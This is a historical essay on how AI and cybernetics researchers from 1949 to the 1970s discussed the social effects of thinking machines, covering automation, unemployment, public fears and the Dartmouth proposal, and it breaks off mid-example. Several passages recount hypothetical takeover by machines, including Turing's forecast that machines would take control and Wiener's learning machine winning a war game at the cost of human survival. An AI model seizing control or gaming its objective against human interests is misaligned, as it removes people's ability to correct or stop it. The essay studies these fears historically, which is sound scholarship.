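# How computing communities of the 1950s to 1970s framed the social consequences of artificial intelligence

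## Who built and studied thinking machines, and what they could have worried about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that count as intelligent when people do them. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the first known use of the name was in 1955, when the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, for money. For the next quarter of a century, people in the field argued mostly about whether such machines were possible, and less often about how they would affect everyone else. The debate about social effects began around 1949 with worries about automatic factories and continued to the end of the 1970s in papers, opinion polls, private letters and a handful of meetings. It extended as far as whether people would stay in control.

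### The groups and who paid them

The oldest group formed around Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, grew out of wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. In cybernetic terms, a person reaching for a glass and a torpedo following a ship both correct their movement by feedback, meaning information about how far off target they still are. The group was a loose circle of engineers, biologists and mathematicians, and its exact size is unknowable. According to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), the US Navy and Air Force sponsored symposia on self-organising systems, and the military fully supported the laboratory of the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster at the University of Illinois.

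The group that took up the name AI was very small at first. About ten of them met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 on a Rockefeller grant of $7,500, which mainly covered the academics' salaries and expenses. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) stresses how much the project owed to industry. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM signed the proposal with McCarthy and another young mathematician, Marvin Minsky. Their support gave the two younger men credibility they would otherwise have lacked.

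McCarthy and Minsky started the MIT laboratory in 1957 under a spoken agreement that gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine in return for helping to supervise six graduate students. At the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Herbert Simon, who had trained in political science and economics, worked with the mathematician Allen Newell on programs that imitated human problem solving. McCarthy left MIT in 1963 to found a laboratory at Stanford. Britain's main centre was Edinburgh, where Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who had become a geneticist, set up a department in 1967 with the psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. The department's members called the field machine intelligence. Researchers moved between these places and invited one another to their meetings. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell,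 2023) treats them as a single "establishment".

Most of the American money came from the armed forces. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that the Air Force set up after the Second World War, employed Newell, hired Simon as a consultant and owned the computer they used. Funding became much larger after the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research in 1962. Project MAC, an ARPA programme at MIT, had a budget of $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. That yearly share was about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who first ran the ARPA office, justified the spending by arguing that AI was a key to better military command-and-control systems.

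By contrast, IBM, the dominant computer maker, became less interested in AI. It hired McCarthy for a time after Dartmouth, when it seemed likely to pursue the field vigorously. Around 1960, however, an internal report recommended strongly against broad support for AI, although work on chess and checkers continued.

Professional groups for AI formed once there were enough people to join them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main US society of computer scientists, formed a special interest group on AI, SIGART, in 1966. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about double the 1969 number, and 3,500 by mid-1978, when one ACM member in eleven belonged. Many of these members were interested onlookers, so the nearly 1,000 people who registered for the field's international conference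 in 1977 may be a better measure of how many worked in AI. In Britain, Michie and the mathematician I. J. Good sat on the first steering committee of a study group within the British Computer Society. The group became an independent society in 1974, as Alonso recounts.

Historians disagree about how military funding affected the field. Some think AI served American power. Haigh is inclined to see its founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War spending to their own obsessions, and points out that military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s anyway. For the debate about consequences, it probably mattered more that AI had few sponsors than that they were military. AI had almost nothing to sell commercially, so the big laboratories depended on persuading a few officials that a spectacular success was close. Anyone in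 those laboratories who also warned that the success might be dangerous did so in front of their funders.

### What the machines could do

The showpiece of 1956 was the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw wrote to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It searched for proofs somewhat as a skilled logician would. Until then people had used computers mainly for arithmetic, so a machine that handled logical formulas was novel.

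Daniel Bobrow's 1964 MIT thesis described STUDENT, a program that solved school algebra problems written in ordinary English sentences. It could not handle any other subject. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, counted it among the first demonstrations that a language program does better when it has some grasp of what the sentences are about.

The programs that impressed people by 1976 each held expert knowledge of one narrow field. DENDRAL, developed at Stanford by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, worked out the structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the molecule's fragments. It kept lists of required and forbidden substructures and discarded every candidate that violated either list. Michie reported that one ether had 11,428,365 conceivable arrangements of its atoms. The mass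 spectrum and DENDRAL's chemical theory cut these to 22,366, and one further measurement left a single candidate. By 1973 the program outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compound.

The machines could do little outside such niches. Michie remarked that a computer could fly to the Moon and back more easily than it could go down to the tobacconist's, because equations describe the whole of a spacecraft's world, while the stairs may be blocked and the front door locked. A robot at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, without vision. No machine that existed before 1980 could have taken over anything. Fears of a takeover were forecasts, as uncertain as the forecasts of success. Worries about factory automation were different, because by Hong's figures American manufacturers had gone from seven general-purpose digital computers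 in 1951 to 7,500 within ten years.

### Two questions

People in the field asked whether, how and how soon a machine with a given intellectual ability could be built (the feasibility question). The social-impact question is how building and using such a machine would affect people and institutions. Simon addressed the two almost side by side in 1960. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and that "men will retain their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible manipulation" of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Comparative advantage is the economist's principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, so people can keep jobs that a machine could also do. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources, notes that later writers often quote the twenty-year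 prediction and leave out the economics. Without the economics, it is easy to read Simon as predicting that people would have nothing left to do.

People who expected human-level machines within twenty years had more reason to think about what would follow, and they were mostly the builders. Sceptics could dismiss the whole matter as premature, but even they could worry about the dangers that require only a fast machine in a position of trust, not a very clever one.

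Researchers usually wrote more about whether thinking machines were feasible than about their social consequences, even in papers whose titles named those consequences. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote chiefly about programming in ordinary language, brain-like networks and the likely cost of an artificial brain, and mentioned overpopulation and unemployment in only one sentence. By 1973, at least some researchers were studying the two questions separately. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, divided their study between what machine intelligence could do and "its potential impact on society".

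### What people feared

The worry about lost jobs reached the widest audience. People usually discussed it as automation, the replacement of human work by self-controlling machinery, and the debate included economists, unions and governments as well as computer people. Oliver Selfridge, an MIT researcher on pattern recognition, suggested in the same 1962 volume as Good that "being unemployed is a harder job than most and should be rewarded accordingly".

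The misuse of machines by governments and armies was a more delicate subject for laboratories with military funding, but researchers did raise it. In April 1971, while planning a meeting on the social responsibility of researchers, Michie included "military dangers" in his summary of the threats. The meeting took place the next year at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, and the participants' list of risks included "aids for political megalomaniacs" and new means of "social detection, persuasion and coercion". Powell found the list in an unpublished outline of the discussion.

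Michie also described how city dwellers might come to depend on a system that no one could fully understand or control, without anyone having chosen that outcome. Cities would use conventional technology to computerise their telephones, electricity, traffic, police and banking, and to link the networks together. Later they would add programs that plan and decide.

The fear that sounds strangest now is that thinking machines would damage human self-image. If reasoning set people apart, a machine that reasoned might take away that distinction even if it never harmed anyone. Michie's 1971 summary listed "undermining the human intellectual self-image" alongside unemployment and military danger. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who disagreed with Michie on much else, also wrote in 1972 about the computer's effect on "man's image of himself".

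The last possible worry was loss of control, meaning that people can no longer understand, correct or stop what machines do. Wiener warned in 1960 that the operators of a fast learning machine "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In the 1970s the usual word was "takeover", which could mean that a machine seizes power, or that officials hand over one decision after another because the machine's answers are usually good. The Serbelloni outline includes "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", which is hard to distinguish from the worry about dependence.

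### What the evidence can prove

Published papers are the easiest evidence to find, but they can appear in print years after they were written. According to a bibliography reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2011), Paul Armer of RAND wrote *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines* as a RAND paper in September 1960, and the trade magazine *Datamation* printed it two and a half years later, in March 1963. Newsletters are closer to conversation. The 1976 volume of SIGART's newsletter, for example, carried part of the quarrel over Weizenbaum's book against AI.

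Newspaper evidence needs more care, because a search for the words "artificial intelligence" mostly measures when journalists adopted them. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) collected *New York Times* abstracts from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that refer to AI, the earliest from 1977. The first worry about AI and jobs appeared in the early 1980s, some twenty years after the height of the automation debate. Quotations in the press can mislead more than missing coverage does. In 1970, *Life* quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser points out that the same article gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

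In 1972, Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and about half of those who answered the question on "takeover" thought the risk negligible. The poll is good evidence that people were discussing the question and that opinion was split. It cannot show what respondents understood by "takeover", or whether those who thought the risk substantial ever thought about it again.

Letters and funders' files are the closest record of what people said in private, but a letter to a foundation is also a request for money, so its writer has a reason to sound worried or hopeful, whichever helps the request. The files are also incomplete. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, attended the Serbelloni meeting, and Michie insisted that she was a full member of it. The official outline leaves her out, so Powell could not establish what she contributed.

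Researchers may therefore have worried about a danger without writing about it, or mentioned it without acting on it. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) says, as is now common in the technical literature, that early AI research largely neglected safety. "Neglected" might mean that researchers never mentioned a danger, never analysed it or never acted on it, which are very different claims.

Mentioning a risk means only naming it, as Good did when he remarked that rival machines might "come into conflict". Analysis explains step by step how the harm would happen, so that others can check the reasoning or object to it. Wiener did this in 1960 for a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war as a game. The machine pursues victory as its rules define it, moves faster than its operators can follow, and may win by those rules at the cost of human survival. Action leaves evidence such as a budget,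 a changed design, a rule, or a decision not to run an experiment. Michie made a modest attempt at action after Serbelloni, when he requested four thousand pounds to study social implications for two years. The remaining questions are who in these communities raised the dangers, how they described them, and what they then did.

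## Turing, the Dartmouth proposal and the question of whether machines can think

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the best-known early paper on thinking machines, is almost entirely about whether they are possible. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid the theoretical groundwork for the general-purpose computer, published it in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would do so well in this test that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

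Turing then answered nine objections. Most were reasons for doubting that a machine could think, such as its lack of a soul or consciousness. Another came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him and that a machine might learn.

Only one of the nine objections Turing considered concerns the consequences of thinking machines. The "Heads in the Sand" objection, as he called it, holds that these would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. This is a bad argument about feasibility, because something dreadful can still be possible. Turing wrote that it was too flimsy to need refuting and that its supporters needed consolation, perhaps from the transmigration of souls. He traced the objection to people's wish to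 believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, a belief he thought was strongest among intellectuals because they value thinking most.

Turing's argument is logically fair, but it does not relieve the dread. A reader of *Mind* could not have learned from it whether Turing himself expected anything dreadful to happen.

### What Turing told other audiences

Turing was more forthcoming in 1951, when he spoke to the 51 Society, a discussion club in Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. He said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took the idea from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872),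 whose characters destroy their machines because they fear this.

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Turing suggested that people might keep machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though they would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us, which people don't worry about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He remarked that speakers on this subject usually offered comfort by naming some human quality that no machine could imitate, but he would not do so because he did not believe that any such limit existed.

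In the two talks, Turing gave reasons why machines might surpass humans, drew a conclusion about control and mentioned turning the machines off as a countermeasure. He did not ask whether this would work, for instance whether people would still be willing to turn off a machine they had come to depend on. Neither talk appeared in print before he died in 1954, so most researchers knew his view of the matter only from the joke about the transmigration of souls.

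### The Dartmouth proposal

According to *Nathaniel Rochester III (1919-2001)* (dmodha, 2006), McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon's proposal to the Rockefeller Foundation was dated 31 August 1955. They asked for $13,500 so that ten people could work together at Dartmouth for two months, more than half of it for six salaries of $1,200 each. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

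The proposal lists seven topics. Three are about computers and programming: how to make better use of existing machines, how to program a computer to use language, and how to measure the size of a calculation. The others are networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction from sensory data, and the role randomness might play in creative thinking. In three sentences on self-improvement, the four men wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some schemes for this already existed and deserved study, and that the question could probably also be studied in the abstract.

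The Dartmouth proposal treated self-improvement as one more ability to program. It did not discuss what would happen if a machine became very good at improving itself, although Turing had already sketched where this might lead and later arguments about runaway machine intelligence depend on it. Nor did it mention jobs, war, public reaction or control.

The omission is weak evidence of what the four men privately thought. They were applying for a grant and needed to persuade the foundation that the work could succeed, which it doubted. Robert Morison, who handled the request there, wrote to McCarthy that the field was challenging in the long run but still hard to grasp clearly. The foundation gave $7,500, a little over half the sum requested, for what the Rockefeller Archive Center describes as a five-week gathering.

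That need continued after 1956. Haigh calls AI "an intellectual brand invented to win funding" in one Communications of the ACM column, and in another he traces the field's birth to the promise that computers would quickly outstrip human reasoning. People who make such a promise spend much of their time defending the claim that they can keep it.

### Predictions with dates

Simon and Newell made the most famous version of the promise. Simon delivered it in a speech to operations researchers in November 1957, and it appeared in print under both names early in 1958. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer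 programs or statements about such programs.

According to a short passage on consequences in the same paper, people would have to consider their role in a world where machines surpassed them in intellectual power and speed. Simon hoped that people would learn where they wanted to go before they acquired the power to get there.

Many people argued about the chess prediction, but hardly anyone took up the hope, since the prediction had a date and could be checked. Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the National Security Agency, called the prediction "fatuous" in *Time Is*, a talk he gave to a military electronics conference in September 1964. He pointed out that a cyclist would win every Olympic footrace if the rules allowed bicycles, but nobody would learn anything about running. Simon still stood by all four predictions that autumn, with three years to go. A computer first beat a reigning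 world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the predicted date.

Campaigne supported the larger project. He told the same audience that if a thinking machine can be built, people must build it as "a matter of self-respect", just as they had to climb Everest and reach the poles. On this view, knowing that the machine is possible is enough to settle whether to build it.

### Armer on hostility to the research

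Paul Armer, who ran computing at RAND, wrote about the hostile reaction to such claims in his 1960 paper *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. The paper aimed to "improve the climate which surrounds research" on machine intelligence. Armer wanted tolerance for the research from people who were sure that machines could never think, but he did not expect to change their minds.

Armer's main argument was that intelligence is a matter of degree. If abilities lie along a continuum, it makes little sense to ask whether a machine has crossed the line into thinking, and researchers can work on moving machines further along it. He also answered some of the standard objections, including Lovelace's that a computer can do only what its programmer tells it.

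Armer's paper presents fear as an obstacle. People who feel that machines threaten their livelihood or their special place in nature have a motive for declaring such machines impossible and for disapproving of anyone who tries to build them. Turing made a similar point about what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, and as psychology it was probably often right. But explaining why people are afraid does not show whether their fears are justified. Computers might put clerks out of work even if every clerk who said so was speaking from wounded pride. Armer needed only for the hostility to subside. To find out whether the fears were justified, he would have had to study workplaces and institutions, which was not the project he had set himself.

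The paper also shows that a researcher in 1960 could take public fear seriously and write about it at length without analysing the dangers. Any count of papers that "discussed social concerns" would include it, which is a reason to be wary of such counts.

### The critics argued about feasibility too

The field's two most prominent opponents mostly did not raise the social question. Mortimer Taube, a librarian and information scientist, argued in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961) that machines handle formal symbols, that human thought and language are not formal in that way, and that much of the research was therefore chasing something impossible. He did believe that the proper relation between people and computers was "one of complementation", with each doing what the other could not, and Campaigne quoted this view with approval. But Taube based his case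 for it on what machines were unable to do.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the more influential attack. Armer had brought him to RAND as a consultant in 1964, apparently expecting an impartial assessment, and RAND issued the result in December 1965 as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky, wrote the fullest early reply. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) identified three claims in Dreyfus's papers: that there is some limit in principle to what computers can achieve, that research had stagnated after early successes, and that programs were already close to the limit.

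Papert's replies were as technical as Dreyfus's claims. Dreyfus reasoned that a computer has a finite number of states while a person can respond to an indefinite number of situations, so a person must sometimes do better. Papert answered that nobody had defined "indefinite" precisely enough for the argument to work. He complained that Dreyfus asked whether computers can play chess instead of how well a computer of a given size can play. He also reported, with some relish, that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

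Papert was an angry opponent of Dreyfus, so his summary is not the best guide to everything Dreyfus meant. Dreyfus did end his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, with a social warning that people might come to think of themselves as machines and become less intelligent as a result. He explicitly set aside the risk of superintelligent computers because he believed they were not coming.

In the preface to his critique of Dreyfus, Papert granted that robots would bring "grave social and psychological problems", and he sympathised with people in the humanities who feared for the social structure and the traditional human self-image. He would have liked to write about how to fit people and machines into one coherent picture. Instead he wrote some sixty pages on Dreyfus's mistakes, because he thought that was the more direct intellectual duty. So even a researcher who considered the social question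 serious put it second to the dispute over feasibility. Papert found that dispute more urgent because he had seen people praise Dreyfus's papers simply for their conclusions.

The dispute over whether machines can think may even have helped the field, because even a book that denies it keeps readers interested in the question. *Imagining the thinking machine* (2021), which studies how a cultural myth of the thinking machine accompanied AI's rise, treats public controversy as part of what sustained the myth.

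### Did IBM play down AI to calm its customers?

The most popular story about fear of thinking machines concerns IBM. Rozek (2014), in *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, gives a lively version in which Rochester returns from Dartmouth saying that machines will do any human work within twenty years. Customers take fright and stop ordering the IBM 701 computer. IBM then suspends its AI research and sends out its salesmen to reassure them that computers can do only what people program them to do. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI gives a more careful account, in which shareholders pressed IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., to explain why he was spending research money on frivolous things, while the marketing staff noticed that talk of "electronic brains" frightened customers.

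Rozek cites no evidence, and some of the details are wrong. Simon wrote the twenty-year sentence in 1960, four years after Dartmouth. A meeting in the summer of 1956 could hardly have ended orders for the 701, since IBM had already replaced it with the 704. Crevier's version has no such obvious errors, but it dates from more than thirty years after the events.

IBM's effort to calm the public is better documented. According to Ensmenger (2010), a historian of computing, the company had been trying since the early 1950s to reassure people that computers were not about to take over the world's affairs. Ensmenger counts IBM's help with *Desk Set* as part of this campaign. In that 1957 film comedy, a broadcasting company's research staff fear that a new computer will replace them, but they keep their jobs. The press had given IBM reason to worry. *Time* asked in 1950 whether man could build a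 superman, and *Collier's* asked a few years later whether a mechanical brain could replace its readers. IBM began its campaign before the Dartmouth meeting, and before the name "artificial intelligence" existed, in response to fears about computers in general.

IBM did also produce an internal report against broad support for AI, which the history from the National Academies Press describes. But there can be many reasons to recommend spending less on a speculative field, and managers who doubted that AI would make money could have done so even if no customers were frightened.

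Evidence that the fear caused the cut is missing, even from the recollections of Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program. In his talk *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalled that IBM "did not take kindly" to an engineer who wasted company time on checkers. He did much of the work on his own time and added a learning feature partly to make the project respectable. He got access to computers because his program could run indefinitely, which made it useful for testing them. At one stage the test crews let him have several 704s from eleven at night until seven in the morning. His account fits the part of the story about frivolous research, but it concerns the years before 1960 and is unrelated to fear.

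Other anecdotes conflict with each other. An introductory book, *Artificial Intelligence*, says that Watson's father, Thomas Watson Sr., refused to back Samuel's program because he did not want the public to picture a menacing IBM machine that beat people at games. McCarthy and Feigenbaum wrote in their 1990 obituary of Samuel that the elder Watson remarked before a demonstration of the same program that it would raise IBM's share price by 15 points, which it did. If investors rewarded IBM for a machine that played checkers, it is harder to believe that such machines generally alarmed them.

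Judging by its staff's public statements, IBM does not seem to have hidden its interest in AI, at least at first. Campaigne's bibliography lists a 1958 paper by Rochester and his colleague Herbert Gelernter, "Intelligent Behavior in Problem-Solving Machines", and another called "A Learning Machine", both from IBM's research journal. In 1962, after the internal report, Samuel published an article with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, in which he predicted that people would be able to program machines to "outperform man in most forms of mental activity".

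Samuel did play down the idea that such machines would act on their own. He wrote that the limitation was "not in the machine but in man", because someone has to understand a task before telling a machine how to do it. He had used this argument against Wiener in 1960, and he repeated it to journalists. It closely resembles the salesmen's line, and both are versions of Lovelace's objection, which Turing and Armer had each tried to refute. Rochester himself had gone to Dartmouth hoping to overcome this limitation. His part of the 1955 proposal was about giving machines originality, so that they could handle problems for which nobody had supplied the rules.

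IBM most likely ran a reassurance campaign and also lost interest in AI. A connection between the two is plausible but unproven. The campaign's message that "computers do only what we tell them" comforts people who fear a rebellious machine, but it offers nothing to a clerk whose employer tells the computer to do the clerk's work. It also doesn't help when the instructions are wrong.

### What the public feared

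In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, Burck (1964) named three fears about computers: that they would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to reduce most people to a humiliating and inferior role, and that their neat answers would tempt people to stop making important decisions for themselves. Burck had dismissed the fear of unemployment earlier in the same series. To judge the other two, he wrote, "we must examine artificial-intelligence research".

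So the article surveys at length what programs could and could not do. Samuel's checkers program regularly beat him, but no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. A computer in California produced verse that was grammatical but meaningless. Minsky thought that computers would be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years, provided that very smart people worked very long hours. Samuel thought that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that a copy would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But his figures of 10 billion cells with at most 10,000 connections each give a total of about one trillion dollars, about a millionth of his estimate.

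The fear that people would hand over their decisions to machines did not fit this treatment, because people can hand decisions to a machine that is not intelligent. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people, but that they were dangerous because they did not. A human official is supposed to do the right thing even when something unexpected happens, while a computer can deal only with the situations its programmer foresaw. David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had made a related argument in *Science*. A computer that plots the route of a new highway from physical measurements may ignore the ugliness the road creates, and its crisp answer discourages people from asking about it. They also worried that military systems would react too fast for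 the people nominally in charge to make any judgment.

Burck thought the case one-sided. He argued that a business that surrendered its judgment to a computer would lose out to smarter competitors, and he took the existence of such warnings as a sign that others would probably heed them. The argument about competition has some force for companies, but much less for an air defence command or a highway department, which have no competitor to punish them in time. On the military problem, Burck said only that experts were already studying it.

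The public's unease affected researchers' language. According to Burck, many shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it aroused what they considered irrelevant emotional responses, such as the feeling that imitating the brain was sacrilegious.

In the best-known study of public opinion, published in 1970, Robert Lee surveyed about 3,000 American adults. He asked how far they agreed with a series of statements about computers, and found two groups of statements that tended to attract the same answers. Lee called the first view of the computer a "beneficial tool" and the second an "awesome thinking machine". Noble summarises the first as treating the computer as an instrument of human purposes and the second as treating it as "a relatively autonomous entity".

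The second group of answers is evidence that ordinary people had encountered the idea of a machine with a mind of its own. It does not show that they expected machines to take over, or even that they believed computers could think like humans. They could have thought the machines were enormously powerful without thinking of them as minds.

When pollsters asked about particular harms, the answers had more to do with daily life. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) found that 92% of adults agreed that nobody can escape the influence of computers, almost the same share as in a 1971 survey by *Time* and the American computing societies. More than a third thought that computers dehumanise society to some extent, and about a quarter thought that they destroy more jobs than they create. Creative Computing questioned 843 people, and a magazine for computer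 enthusiasts is unlikely to have reached a typical cross-section of the public, so the agreement with the earlier survey is stronger evidence than the exact percentages.

Lee's two groups of answers were also largely independent of each other, so a person could consider computers very useful and still find them unnerving. If that is right, a company could convince people that its machines were helpful tools without much reducing their unease about thinking machines.

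## Automation and jobs, from Wiener's 1949 warning to the 1966 US commission

Unemployment was the only consequence of thinking machines that governments took up in the 1950s and 1960s. Norbert Wiener, a member of the computing community, had warned unions about it several years before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence".

### Wiener and the unions

Wiener's first public refusal concerned weapons. In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, Wiener (1947) turned down a request for a copy of a wartime paper from an engineer working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company. He argued that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians. He admitted that the engineer could get the paper from the government, but he refused as a protest, and did so publicly so that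 other scientists could decide what they would do in his place.

Automation was harder to refuse, because other engineers would soon have the same ideas. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) compared two industrial revolutions. The first had devalued the human arm, because no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He wrote that the second would devalue the human brain, at least for simpler, more routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

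By then Wiener had spoken to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of American unions. They listened sympathetically but could not take the matter further. Wiener concluded that union officials understood wage disputes well but were unprepared for larger questions about the future of work.

In the spring of 1949, as Noble recounts, General Electric twice invited Wiener to speak to its engineers about automatic control, and he refused both times. He then approached a union researcher and an official of the typographers' union, without result. On 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. The letter, which circulates as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), described how to build an automatic factory. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from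 thermometers and photoelectric cells, drive the machinery, and check the results through further instruments. Wiener wrote that such equipment would lead to "the factory without employees", and gave the car assembly line as an example. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years. If a war took workers into the armed forces and industry hurried to replace them with machines, there might be large-scale unemployment within two years.

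Wiener asked Reuther to take the threat seriously enough to form a policy on it. He suggested that the unions might get ahead of the corporations by helping to make the machines, with the profits going to an organisation that served labour, or might decide that the ideas should be suppressed. He offered to support either course without payment, but warned that his own silence would not stop others from speaking.

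Reuther answered, and his correspondence with Wiener lasted from 1949 to 1952, according to the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009). *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) reports that the two men considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists to deal with technological change, but the plan fell through. Years later, Reuther told a conference that he still hoped for "some formal mechanism" to bring labour and science together.

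The unions kept working on the subject, and in April 1955 the CIO held a national conference on automation, mainly to press Congress for an investigation. The papers were published as *The Challenge of Automation*. One speaker, Donald Campbell of MIT, had written a newspaper article on automatic factories with Wiener the year before. Congress held hearings, and the subcommittee in charge was pleased to report that "not a single witness" had opposed automation, as quoted in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*. The unions mostly wanted a share of the gains and some protection for people who lost their jobs, which was less drastic than either course Wiener had proposed.

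### How the forecast fared

Wiener presented his forecast to a general audience in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and predicted unemployment beside which "even the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke". Around the same time, *Time* reported that he had repeated the warning at a management society's dinner in New York. Luther Gulick, who ran an institute of public administration, estimated there that intelligent machines would replace some 7.5 million workers in ten years. In the book's 1954 second edition, Wiener wrote that meetings with businessmen had made him more hopeful.

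The crisis Wiener predicted did not happen when he expected it. The Korean War began less than a year after his letter to Reuther, and when it ended, American unemployment was about 3%. At the end of 1965, sixteen years after the letter, it was about 4%.

Some workplaces fit Wiener's warning much better. American oil refineries were among the first plants to adopt computer control, and by Noble's figures their production workforce fell from 113,800 in 1947 to 81,900 in 1964. At one refinery in Baytown, Texas, total employment fell by over 40% between 1948 and 1962, and 38% of the displaced workers became long-term unemployed. The remaining workers lost bargaining power, which a national unemployment rate does not measure. When the refinery union went on strike in the early 1960s, supervisors found that they could run the plants without the strikers.

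Industrialists usually answered with examples of their own. Benjamin Fairless, chairman of U.S. Steel, called the fears "just plain silly" in a speech that Time's *Automation* reported. He pointed out that the number of telephone operators had risen by 79% between 1940 and 1950, although more people were dialling their own calls. His example is good evidence that demand for a service can grow faster than a machine saves labour. But that depends on the service, and there would be no demand for oil refined by hand.

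### The MIT lectures of 1961

MIT marked its centenary in the spring of 1961 with a series of lectures on computers. *Computers and the World of the Future* (Greenberger, 1962) collects them and was first published under the more accurate title *Management and the Computer of the Future*. The speakers included the novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow, Jay Forrester of MIT's management school, Herbert Simon, John McCarthy, the programming expert Alan Perlis, the mathematician John Kemeny and the Bell Laboratories engineer John Pierce. Wiener, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon joined the discussions.

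Most of the lectures were about how computers might help managers, universities and libraries, and how one machine could serve many people. McCarthy suggested that companies might one day sell computing as a public utility, like the telephone. Snow came closest to a warning, and his concern was who holds power over computers. He was troubled that very small groups of people, most of them scientists, were making decisions on which everyone's life might depend, while the people who carried out the decisions did not fully understand the arguments.

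Simon's lecture, which Minsky and others discussed, was about programs that simulate human thinking. It was part of the debate over feasibility. Simon had addressed employment elsewhere, as an economist.

### Simon's argument that people would keep their jobs

In 1960, Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. This had not happened by 1980, and in November 2026 the researcher Ege Erdil still gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

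His argument from comparative advantage does not depend on the date. Suppose that a town has one machine and one worker, and that the machine is better at everything:

| | Invoices in a day | Trenches in a day | Invoices given up for each trench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Worker | 50 | 5 | 10 |

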